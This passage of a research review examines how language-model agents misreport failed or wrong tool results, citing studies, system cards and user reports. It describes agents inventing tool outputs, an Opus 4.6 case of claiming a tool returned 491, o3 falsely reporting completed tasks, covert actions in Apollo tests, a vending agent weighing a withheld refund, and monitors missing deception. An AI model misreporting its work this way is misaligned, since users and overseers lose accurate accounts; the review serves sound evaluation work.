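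Three other models showed the same pattern, but the paper gives only the differences between prompts for them. Replacing the neutral prompt with the deployment prompt raised fabrication by 17.49 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6.24 for gpt-oss-120b and 15.33 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 5.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Absolute rates were higher for the smaller models. All four models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

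### Failures that look like data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 longer tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. Each task offered a second way to reach the answer. The harness made a call fail in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a partial result. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents gave the right answer in 45.6%, reported the failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported value in 17.3%. That last rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

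Partial results led to a wrong value most often, in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% for a denied file permission. In one run, the agent received half of a file's rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750. To confirm that the returned content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned at the same point in the same tasks. The agents stated a wrong value in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty one, and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

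Explicit denials brought the fabrication rate to zero for the single lookups in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, but not here. The second route probably explains much of the difference. An agent that receives a clear error can keep looking and pick up a wrong value elsewhere, whereas a model whose only tool has failed can do little except report the failure. Kaynar and colleagues also count any wrong value as a fabrication, wherever it came from. The $32,000 answer, for example, is the correct sum of the rows the agent received, so the agent followed an incomplete result.

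The agents rarely checked suspicious data. In 91% of runs where a call returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Removing the reasoning they wrote before each action raised the overall rate of wrong values from 17.3% to 25.6%, so writing it apparently helps them catch some bad data.

An empty return is harder to classify. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, tool results marked as successful that contained an empty list, a null, an unknown error code or a fragment of a record. Under a neutral prompt, Singh counted 56.6% of 396 valid responses as fabrication, about four times the rate in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. Much of the difference may come from how Singh defined fabrication. When a lookup returned nothing for a user ID, Singh counted the reply that no profile data was available for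 that user as fabrication. But a working database also returns nothing when the user does not exist, so the model could not tell whether the lookup had failed.

Singh also added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to prioritize privacy and data security. Responses that blamed a privacy or security rule for the failed lookup rose from 1 of 396 to 15 of 380, and nine of the 15 involved the medical-records tool. These refusals had some basis, since the new prompt forbade sharing restricted information, but nobody had applied that rule to the record in question, and the responses concealed that the lookup was broken.

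In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found ambiguous empty results in live commercial services. One people-search service returned 28,417 matches when the seniority field contained "vp" and none when it contained "vice_president", though both responses were marked successful. The service expected specific terms that its published description did not list.

Li and colleagues then ran twelve models on ordinary requests to such services and examined 94 runs that ended with zero matches. In 41% of them, the model told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number from its memory. In 11 runs the model tried synonyms for its search term, but none matched because the service accepted only its own unpublished terms.

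Listing the accepted values in the tool's machine-readable description fixed the problem for the worst field. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts without the list and in none of the 89 with it. Two other services produced no misleading empty returns, partly because the models could guess standard codes such as "en" for English. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose platform provided the connection to these services.

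When a service's description listed the permitted values or formats, all 111 malformed calls that Li and colleagues scored produced an error. When only a sentence in the documentation stated the permitted values or formats, 44 of 61 malformed calls failed without producing an error.

A harness can also warn the agent when a tool's result looks wrong. In *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), a program compared each result with patterns from normal runs and attached a notice when something looked impossible, such as a negative price. The notice also listed other tools the agent could try. Task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, but a notice without the list gave no gain. The study didn't measure honesty, so a warning alone might still make an agent more likely to admit failure.

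### A status line before the answer

The remedy in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* is a three-sentence addition to the system prompt. The model must write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on one line, then give its answer on the next. It must choose FAILED "whenever the tool did not return a usable value for what was asked", which includes an error, an empty result, a null, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape.

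Adding the instruction cut the rate of dishonest responses from 14.10% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6 responses). On 92 of the 688 questions, the response changed from dishonest to honest, and on one it changed the other way. The researchers had chosen the instruction using eight of the company systems and then confirmed it on the other eight.

| Instruction about tool returns | Dishonest rate (%) |
|---|---|
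| Base the answer on the return (deployment prompt) | 14.10 |
| Stronger order to follow the return | 12.06 |
| Deployment prompt plus an order to verify the return | 6.54 |
| Order to verify, in place of the order to follow | 4.51 |
| Deployment prompt plus the status line | 0.87 |

A stronger order to follow the tool does not specify what the model should do with "#Zx!!", and a model that obeys it literally will repeat the string. An order to verify directs the model to look for a problem but still leaves it with an instruction to answer. The researchers argue that the status line works because it gives the model something it may do instead of answering. The order to follow the tool is still in the prompt, so they conclude that the order was not the main problem.

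The comparison doesn't fully establish this explanation, because the status line also makes the model judge what the tool returned before it writes anything else, and the instruction describes most of the failures in the test. Both halves of the data contain the same eight kinds of failure, so the confirmation doesn't show how well the instruction works on kinds it doesn't mention. A version of the instruction that named the FAILED state without listing examples would help separate these effects.

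The addition also helped under the frameworks' own prompts, though less. On the eight company systems held back for confirmation, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'.

A developer can read the status line with a simple text search, so it could serve as an alarm. When the model wrote FAILED, the judge labelled the rest of the response honest more than 99.6% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated 45.8% to 49.1% of the time, so a missing line is also a warning.

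These figures show that a FAILED line is trustworthy when the tool has failed. The test contains no good returns, so it can't measure how often the model would write FAILED above one. That error would deprive users of correct answers, and Sun's calculator warnings showed that it can happen with smaller models. Some responses also had a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation of the failure.

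The instruction can't help a model that has not detected the problem. Kaynar and colleagues tried a related instruction, which told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. It cut wrong values after a denied permission from 15% of runs to 6%, but after partial results the rate went from 38% to 40%. Partial results can be hard to detect because half of a table can look like a whole one. The truncated returns in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* stop visibly before the requested value, and they misled few models.

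The model writes the status line, so the line is the model's judgement and not a record of what the tool did. A harness can produce a real record. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for every call it runs, using a key the model does not have. If an answer cites a call that has no receipt, a program can identify the claim as false.

### Answers written before the call runs

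In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and looked for *fabricated tool use*, where the answer reports a tool's result although no tool produced any output. A rule-based program found it in 0.0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are lower bounds, because the program missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. Gurram treats the judge's rates as provisional until people have labelled the runs.

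| Model | Runs with a tool call (%) | Fabricated, by the program (%) | Fabricated, by the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0 | 38.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0 | 17.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

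The harness used the ReAct format, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as ordinary text. The model writes a request as a line labelled "Action" with the tool's name, followed by the arguments, and puts its answer for the user after the label "Final Answer".

Most harnesses of this kind set a *stop sequence*, a string that halts the model as soon as it appears, so that the model can't write past its own tool request. Gurram's harness had none, so a model could ask for the weather in London and then, in the same piece of text, write a final answer giving a temperature. The harness checked the text for a final answer first, and if it found one, it ended the run without executing the request. The user would then see a temperature that hadn't come from the tool.

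In 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model got no tool output, the model wrote a tool request and its final answer in the same piece of text.

LangChain's parser for this format, by contrast, raises an error if it finds both a tool request and a final answer, so the premature answer does not reach the user. Stop sequences can fail too. In *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025), the harness relied on models stopping at the word "Observation", which introduces the tool's return. Mixtral did, but Llama 3 models kept writing past it, so the developers used the word "Response" and chose the stop sequence according to the model.

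Most current systems use *native function calling* instead, in which the harness receives the model's structured request separately from any text for the user. Qwen2.5-14B made a tool call in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with native function calling. The effect on fabrication follows from a simple product:

fabricated tool use = (share of runs with no call) × (share of those runs that report a result anyway)

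Qwen2.5-14B made no call in 78 runs, or 39% of the total. By the judge's count, it still reported a result in 52 of those (67%), which is 26% of all runs. Under native function calling, 6.5% of runs had no call. If the model reported a result in 67% of those runs too, the overall rate would be about 4%. This is a projection, because Gurram did not report that rate, but the rate can't exceed 6.5%.

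Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, found a similar effect on chemistry questions. Three models called a tool in 84% to 90% of runs when they wrote their requests as text and in 100% with native function calling. When the harness instead rejected the first answer given without a tool call, the tool-call rate rose from 84% to 99% for Qwen3-8B and from 50% to 77% for Phi-4, but only from 89% to 91% for Llama-3.1-8B.

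Small differences in prompt wording can also make models call tools less often. On questions about networks, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. The variation almost disappeared when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the answer-format instructions from each prompt. Even with native function calling, Qwen3-8B's call rate on mathematics problems ranged from 24% to 84% across five wordings. However, a model that skips the calculator is not fabricating a result if it presents the working as its own.

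The harness is therefore sometimes at fault when a model seems to ignore its tools. In a harness like Gurram's, Soni's Tool-Skip label from ToolFailBench would count a request that the harness dropped as the model's failure. Malformed arguments, as in MemToC, can lead to the same misattribution. Attributing the fault requires a log that shows whether the model wrote a request, whether the harness ran it, and whether the result arrived before the answer.

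Missing calls can also make a model look better than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly ever executed a call, so the harness had almost no arguments to corrupt, yet Gurram's earlier analysis credited the model with rejecting 95% of the wrong arguments substituted into its calls. A crude scoring method, which looked for words from a reference text in the answer, rated the model correct on 63.4% of ordinary tasks. It was correct on 5.6% when its answers were checked against what the tools would have returned.

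The simulated tools do not seem to be what causes models to fabricate tool use. Gurram ran four OpenAI models on a separate set of 80 tasks, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated tool use in 13.8% of runs with the simulated tools and 11.6% with the real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Models also differ in how often they report results from tools that never ran. In Gurram's harness, Hermes-3 and GPT-4o mini both made no call in about 60% of runs, but by the judge's count Hermes-3 reported a tool's result in 77% of those runs and GPT-4o mini in 24%. A harness that ran every request would have prevented most of these answers, but not removed the difference between the two models.

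## Reports on agents in scientific, commercial and everyday use

Developers, outside testers and ordinary users have also reported agents whose answers did not match what their tools returned. A single report shows that this can happen, and a full record of the run can show how. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing the number of runs in which it could have happened, which few reports include.

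### Scientific agents and their own evidence

According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, AI agents working on laboratory problems ignored evidence in 68% of tasks. The figure comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), in which Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues gave agents problems in eight scientific domains. Some problems mainly required following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required working out something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contained or how a network of resistors was wired. Some of the agents' tools simulated an experiment, and others operated a real atomic force microscope, which maps surfaces at nanometre scale. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, each in two harnesses, over more than 25,000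 runs.

To study how the agents reasoned, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in about 620 runs, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence. It then linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the judgement it supported. A run counted as ignoring evidence if it contained at least one piece of evidence that the agent never used. For example, a run would count if the agent did a flame test on a mystery solution, got back a colour and never referred to it again.

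In 53% of runs, the agent proposed a hypothesis that it never tested. It never revised a belief in 71% of runs, and it used several independent tests on one hypothesis in only 7%.

A rate of "at least once per run" rises with the amount of evidence in the run. If an agent collects n pieces of evidence and leaves each one unused with probability u, independently of the others, the share of runs with some unused evidence is

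1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

An agent with ten pieces of evidence per run and an 89% chance of using each one would still leave some unused in 69% of runs. The results by model suggest that something like this is happening.

| Share of runs (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
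| A hypothesis never tested | 48 | 44 | 72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three and tended to make more tool calls than the others. It left evidence unused most often but also revised its hypotheses most often. In 8% to 24% of runs, far below the headline figure, evidence counted against a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed another. These unresolved contradictions are the closest thing here to an override.

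Science News also reports that the agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. That figure is the share of all runs that contained such a revision, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how often agents revised their output when the evidence did contradict their hypothesis.

The labelling may also have inflated the count of unused evidence. The labelling model was instructed to add a link only where the text explicitly supported it and to omit it when uncertain, so evidence that an agent used without mentioning it would be counted as unused. Experts who reviewed 25 runs agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they seem to have judged only the links the model added, which would not reveal the links it missed.

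Ríos-García and colleagues blame the models more than the harnesses. In their analysis of which runs succeeded, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%. They conclude that the bad habits persist across harnesses, but they labelled runs from only one of the two, the ReAct format, because it makes the agent write out its reasoning. Their evidence that the harness hardly matters is therefore stronger for whether agents succeed than for how they use evidence. All three models are also well behind current ones.

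Labelling finished runs can't establish that agents defer to their tool results. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers gave agents biological data and either removed the evidence for the expected answer or reversed it so that it supported a different one. As a control, they made changes that should not matter, such as shuffling the cells and genes and renaming identifiers. With these control changes, the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as when the researchers reran the original task.

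When the evidence pointed the other way, the answer followed it in 61% of runs and stayed the same in 30%. When the evidence was missing, agents often reported that the data did not support an answer but then gave the expected one. The Claude agents earned 77% of the benchmark's credit without the evidence, presumably because they recognised the biology and answered from general knowledge. A biologist might also distrust data that contradicted a well-established finding, so some of the 30% could be defensible. Presenting an answer as a finding from the data after noting that the data do not support it is harder to defend.

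Two smaller studies suggest how this happens over a long project. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent built to plan its own research spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief, moving straight from evidence to further hypotheses or tests. The measure captures only written updates, so the agent may have adjusted its views without recording them.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) examines 64 of 105 submissions by nine agents to open research problems. It reports agents accepting results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence, and the opposite fault of trusting their own checks too much. In one case, an agent relied on a checking program through several later reviews without confirming that the program covered the original plan, and required experiments were missing at the end. The agent had written the program itself and followed its results, but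 the program tested too little. The paper describes both behaviours as recurring, which is less precise about their frequency than a count would be.

### An answer worked out before the return arrived

AI companies publish a *system card* with many new models, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one misreported tool return in unusual detail. In automated audits, when a tool returned something inaccurate or surprising, Opus 4.6 sometimes claimed that the tool had returned the expected value. In one test environment, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

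This response was both a correct override and a fabrication. The answer was right, but no tool had returned it.

When Anthropic's researchers first examined the model's internals, they found features (internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts) related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model had intended to mislead. They computed an *attribution graph*, which traces how features influence one another and the model's next word.

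The problem described a program, and the model worked out the program's answer while reading the description, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the description. The tool then returned 492, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on that result. When the model wrote its answer, the tool's result made 492 more likely, but the model's earlier calculation made 491 more likely and had the stronger effect, so the model answered 491.

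Features related to deception and mistakes were active on the words after the model wrote "491". The researchers also used an *activation oracle*, a version of the model trained to describe internal states in words. Its description just after "491" was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

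Anthropic concludes that the false report came from the earlier calculation and that the model noticed the discrepancy only afterwards. The order of events supports this, although the oracle's descriptions are also written by a model and could be wrong. After noticing the discrepancy, the model did not correct it for the user.

The case resembles the conflict that Varlamov and colleagues' probe suggested in two small models, which wrote the tool's wrong answer while the right one seemed to be available. Opus 4.6 gave its own answer instead. The same mechanism could produce the harmful overrides that Xu and colleagues found in mathematics, if the model's earlier calculation were wrong, but that is a guess because the tool was wrong in the episode Anthropic traced. Anthropic's account also gives no rate for the behaviour.

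### Rates in the laboratories' tests

OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that its earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. The company thinks models can learn such behaviour in training when an imperfect grader rewards a confident false answer. It tested o3 and GPT-5 on questions with a broken browsing tool, on coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access, and on questions about images it had removed.

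Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports how often the models acted covertly across 24 test environments. In one environment, the model takes measurements with one tool and reports them to an auditor with another, and the testers check whether it misreports them. This is much easier to judge than a written answer, because a program can compare the two records.

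Two summaries of Anthropic's system cards give similar figures for Claude models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* covers prompts that require a tool the model does not have. Earlier Claude models often invented tool calls and results, as if a shell or database had run, while Claude Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work.

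| Test | Earlier model, dishonest or invented (%) | Later model, dishonest or invented (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool broken | o3: 61 | GPT-5: 11 |
| Coding task with an obstacle | o3: 47 | GPT-5: 17 |
| Image missing | o3: 87 | GPT-5: 9 |
| Covert actions in 24 environments | o3: 5.12 | GPT-5: 2.46 |
| Required tool missing | Claude Opus 4.6: 74.0 | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2 |
| Summary of coding work | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 4.6 |

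The later model, GPT-5, did much better on every test. But OpenAI had trained it on tasks with broken tools, impossible coding assignments and missing inputs, rewarding it for admitting that it could not do them. Its gains on tests of the same kinds may overstate how honest it is about other faults. Apollo also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which lacks the usual safety training. It acted covertly in 28.36% of cases, against 2.46% for the ordinary version, so training makes a large difference to this behaviour.

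Nearly all of these tests put the model in a situation that invites a false report, and such situations are less common in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore also used a program to check the models' reasoning for deception in a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On OpenAI's own test set, the program caught 84% of deceptive responses, and 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive.

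If the program caught the same proportion in real conversations, the true rate r can't exceed the flagged rate divided by 0.84:

r ≤ 4.8% ÷ 0.84 ≈ 5.7% for o3

r ≤ 2.1% ÷ 0.84 = 2.5% for GPT-5

The true rates would be lower still, because some flags were false alarms. The figures also cover all responses, including those that didn't involve a tool, and all kinds of deception, including failing to cite sources when told to. The share of failed tool calls that led to a false report could therefore be much higher than 2.5%, as the 11% on the broken browsing tool suggests.

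Recent documents on newer models do not isolate this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's safety overview does not separate out misreported tool results. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Monitors that read this reasoning may therefore miss more, so a fall in flagged deception could partly reflect poorer detection.

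*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an outside account of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, describes six recurring patterns of failure in 886 sessions of internal use. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. These sessions are closer to real work than the tests in the table. The patterns show what to look for, but they can't be compared with the earlier rates without the number of sessions each one affected.

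### Commercial and everyday cases

The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business. According to Anthropic, the model promised a customer a $3.50 refund and later wrote in its reasoning that it had not sent the payment. Because "every dollar counts," it considered keeping the money and telling the customer that the refund was on its way. It rejected that as dishonest, then considered not replying because the customer would "probably give up." The model had tracked its own actions correctly, so reading tool results more accurately would not have helped. Its system prompt made its bank balance the only measure of success, and Anthropic advises developers to be careful with such instructions.

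AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a distortion that grew as agents passed information to one another. Several agents were emailing charities to promote a tool, and one organisation, Heifer, replied that it could not accept their request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Over tens of emails, the Claude agents embellished the claim. One email to another charity, GiveDirectly, said that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, although o3 had done that.

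A Claude Opus model had interpreted its own email from Heifer correctly but failed to notice that the other agents were contradicting it. A test that compares each tool result with the next message would have caught the first misreading but missed most of what followed, because the later agents were relying on one another's summaries. If each summary kept a fact intact 95% of the time, a chain of ten would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

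Science News reports that the YouTuber FatherPhi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok over live video what would happen to a pen held horizontally in both hands if one hand let go. They predicted that the loose end would swing down. FatherPhi then let go on camera and easily held the pen level with the other hand, but ChatGPT answered, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." Gemini and Grok struggled in similar ways.

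The article rules out a problem with vision because the chatbots could identify the pen's colour and brand. But one still image is enough for that, while seeing that the pen stayed level requires following it over time. The videos show that a chatbot can report an observation that matches its prediction and contradicts the scene, but not whether it misperceived the scene or disregarded what it saw.

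Sometimes a developer deliberately makes a tool return a wrong result and is surprised by the model's answer. In *Force tool calling*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Set27 described changing a course's demonstration calculator so that its "add" operation subtracted. The altered calculator returns −1.1 for 3.1 + 4.2. The system prompt told the model, Grok 4 Fast, to rely on tools, but another forum member concluded from the record that it had ignored the tool's result in favour of its own reasoning.

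If so, the override was correct and easy, since two positive numbers can't have a negative sum. Yang and colleagues found that models were much less likely to adopt a wrong value when its sign had flipped. One sum is weak evidence of how Grok would treat a less obvious error, such as 7.4.

Set27 reported that telling the model to "rely on tool calls" made no difference, while telling it to "strictly follow the tool output" worked. The second instruction helps a developer who wants to confirm that the calculator's output reaches the answer, but it makes the answer worse for a user who wants to know what 3.1 + 4.2 is.

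## Prompts, confidence gates and training that change deference

Disconnecting a tool stops a model from repeating the tool's wrong results, but the model also loses the correct ones. A remedy is an improvement only if the model resists wrong results and still uses correct ones, so a test has to measure the two separately.

In MemToC, Varlamov and colleagues set a two-part success criterion before running their experiments. Retention (keeping a right answer when the tool returns a wrong one) had to rise by a statistically significant amount, and correct-tool following (adopting the tool's right answer when the model's memory is wrong) had to show no statistically significant fall.

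After training, Mistral-7B kept its right answers 41.8 percentage points more often, and it repeated wrong returns 40.7 points less often when it had no right answer of its own. It would clearly rank first if models were scored only on resisting wrong returns. But it also followed right returns 27.6 points less often, and it declined to answer after a tool error 57.7 points less often. Training had made it less likely to rely on tools in general. A score based only on how often a model follows the tool has the opposite fault, since a model that copies every return gets full marks.

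The criterion is strict in one respect and lenient in another. It fails a remedy that brings a huge gain in retention at the price of a small but detectable loss in correct-tool following, and it passes a loss too small for the test to detect. A developer who knows roughly how often the tool is wrong can weigh the two instead. Let w be the share of returns that are wrong, K the number of questions the model can answer from memory, and U the number it can't. If a remedy raises retention by R and lowers correct-tool following by F, then

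change in right answers = w·K·R − (1 − w)·U·F

which is positive when

w > U·F ÷ (U·F + K·R)

This leaves out questions on which memory and tool agree, where a remedy could also do some damage.

### One sentence added to the prompt

Varlamov and colleagues tested three prompts on four small models. Each consisted of one instruction inserted after the tool's output, with nothing else changed:

- The *warning* said that tool outputs may be wrong or stale and that the model should weigh them against its own knowledge.
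- *Source assessment* told the model to trust its own knowledge when it was confident, and to follow the tool only when it had no confident knowledge.
- *Abstain-and-flag* told the model to state any discrepancy in one sentence, and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it could not tell which side was right.

On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three wordings of the surrounding prompt, the warning raised retention by 13 points but lowered correct-tool following by 7. Source assessment raised retention by 32 points but lowered correct-tool following by 9. Both fail the criterion because of these drops. Abstain-and-flag cut correct-tool following from 88% to 24%.

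The table gives Llama's rates, in percent, under the benchmark's reference wording. The last column applies the formula above to the 162 questions Llama could answer from memory and the 378 it couldn't.

| Instruction added | Retention | Right return followed | Declined after a tool error | Share of wrong returns at which the instruction breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 87.8 | 89.3 | |
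| Warning | 21.0 | 75.1 | 16.4 | 72 |
| Source assessment | 50.6 | 79.4 | 29.7 | 32 |
| Abstain-and-flag | 12.3 | 23.5 | 89.7 | 98 |

Source assessment would be worth using with a tool that is wrong about a third of the time, an error rate that would be high for a database but perhaps not unusual for a web search. The warning would be worth using only if the tool were wrong most of the time.

The last column undervalues abstain-and-flag because it counts "unknown" the same as a wrong answer. When neither source was right, that instruction reduced the rate at which Llama repeated the tool's wrong result from 71.4% to 18.8%. Where a wrong answer does real harm, that reduction might justify losing some right answers, though losing nearly three-quarters of them is a large loss.

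Gemma-2-9B with source assessment had the best result. Its retention rose from 4.8% to 25.0% under the reference wording, while its correct-tool following stayed at about 80%. But the effects varied widely between models. Abstain-and-flag raised Mistral's retention from 10.2% to 43.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 11.9% to 1.5%.

Varlamov and colleagues found that retention rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction when they pooled the three wordings, but only three of those gains held under each wording separately. A developer who tests one instruction with one prompt template could easily be misled.

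The warning also made models much less likely to decline to answer after a tool error. Llama declined 89.3% of the time without the warning and 16.4% with it, presumably because models told to weigh their own knowledge use it when the tool fails. This can help, since answers from memory are sometimes right.

When Varlamov and colleagues changed the error message from "service unavailable" to "permission denied", Llama fell back on its correct closed-book answer 25 percentage points more often on the 162 questions it knew, but declined 36 points less often on the 378 it didn't. That is about 40 more correct answers and about 136 fewer correct refusals.

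A warning helped Sun and colleagues' models more when the tool was a broken calculator, probably because a model can redo a sum but can't work out who played a part in a television series. The status-line instruction that worked well after failed lookups doesn't help with these conflicts either, because a model that receives a wrong name in the right format has no failure to report.

### Training on right and wrong returns

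Varlamov and colleagues also trained the models in two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) makes a model more likely to write the answers in a set of examples. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to write the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In both cases, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged.

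They built the training examples from the benchmark's own questions, with two pairs for each:

| Tool return | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (the plausible wrong answer) | Verified answer | The return |
| Right (the verified answer) | The return | Plausible wrong answer |

SFT used the same prompts but only the preferred answers. A model trained on these pairs can't succeed by always following or always ignoring the tool, because each policy is right on exactly half of them. To avoid testing a model on facts it had trained on, the researchers split the questions into two halves, kept related questions in the same half, trained on each half and tested on the other.

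In an earlier version of the study, related questions could appear in both the training and test sets, and DPO seemed to raise Llama's retention by 24 points. After Varlamov and colleagues separated the related questions and retrained, the gain fell to 5.8 points.

| Model | Method | Change in retention (points) | Change in correct-tool following (points) | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
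| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | +14.3 | not significant | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | +5.8 | not significant | yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | +17.0 | +5.6 | yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | DPO | +9.3 | not significant | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | no gain | +5.9 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | not significant | not significant | no |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | +41.8 | −27.6 | no |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | +6.0 | −4.5 | no |

Both methods succeeded on Llama and Gemma and failed on Qwen and Mistral, so the starting model seems to matter more than the training method. After SFT, Qwen copied tool outputs more often, whether they were right or wrong, while Mistral copied them less often.

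Even where SFT succeeded, Llama kept just 31.6% of correct answers and Gemma 26.9%. Only SFT on Gemma met the criterion under all three wordings separately.

The training examples may explain part of this pattern. When the tool returns a wrong value, the preferred answer is the verified one, even if the model does not know it. Llama did not know the answers to about 70% of the questions. When the return is wrong on one of these, neither the return nor the model's memory contains the answer that training rewards, and the model has little evidence of the error because the wrong values are deliberately plausible. It may then learn a general habit, such as writing its own guess or copying the tool, instead of learning to judge whether the return is right. Training only on conflicts that the model can resolve from memory would test this.

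The pairs also contain no tool errors, and "I don't know" is never the preferred answer. Seven of the eight trained versions abstained less often after a tool error, all except DPO on Llama. Varlamov and colleagues report that 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method, including both prompting and training, reduced abstention after tool errors or on unanswerable questions.

That count seems slightly too high. It appears to include all 12 combinations with prompts, but under the reference wording, abstain-and-flag barely changed Llama's abstention rate and raised Qwen's from 88.8% to 100%. The general tendency is still clear, so a test of resistance to wrong tool results should include some broken tools.

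The training gains partly carried over to a separate set of multiple-choice science questions with false evidence. On the 185 human-verified questions, DPO raised Gemma's retention from 66.9% to 78.1% when the false answer appeared as a bare value, but only from 31.4% to 36.1% when it appeared in a passage. After training, Gemma also declined to answer only 20.6% of unanswerable questions, down from 28.2%.

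Varlamov and colleagues also tried to change deference by editing the models' internal activity directly, on an earlier version of the benchmark. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into thousands of features, and looked for features that differed between runs where a model kept its answer and runs where it followed the tool. In cases where Gemma had kept its own answer, strengthening the tool-following features raised the rate at which it followed the tool from 3% to 28%. The reverse edit made Gemma and Llama each answer from memory at most 5 points more often. With stronger edits, the models often stopped giving the tool's value but didn't give their own answer either.

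In an attempt to make Gemma rely on itself, an experiment edited the part of the model's activity that represented the tool's text. This completely stopped Gemma from repeating the tool's value, but about a third of its responses then degenerated into repeating the tool's description. Some of the others fabricated a tool result by attributing the model's own answer to the tool, for example stating that the tool had returned Grace Kelly when it had returned another name.

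### A gate based on confidence in the code

When the return comes from a program that the model wrote, the model's certainty while writing the program is a further clue to whether the return is right. Xu and colleagues use it in a method called Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration (ATTC), which requires no training. A monitoring program pauses the model after each code block and computes a confidence score,

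C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

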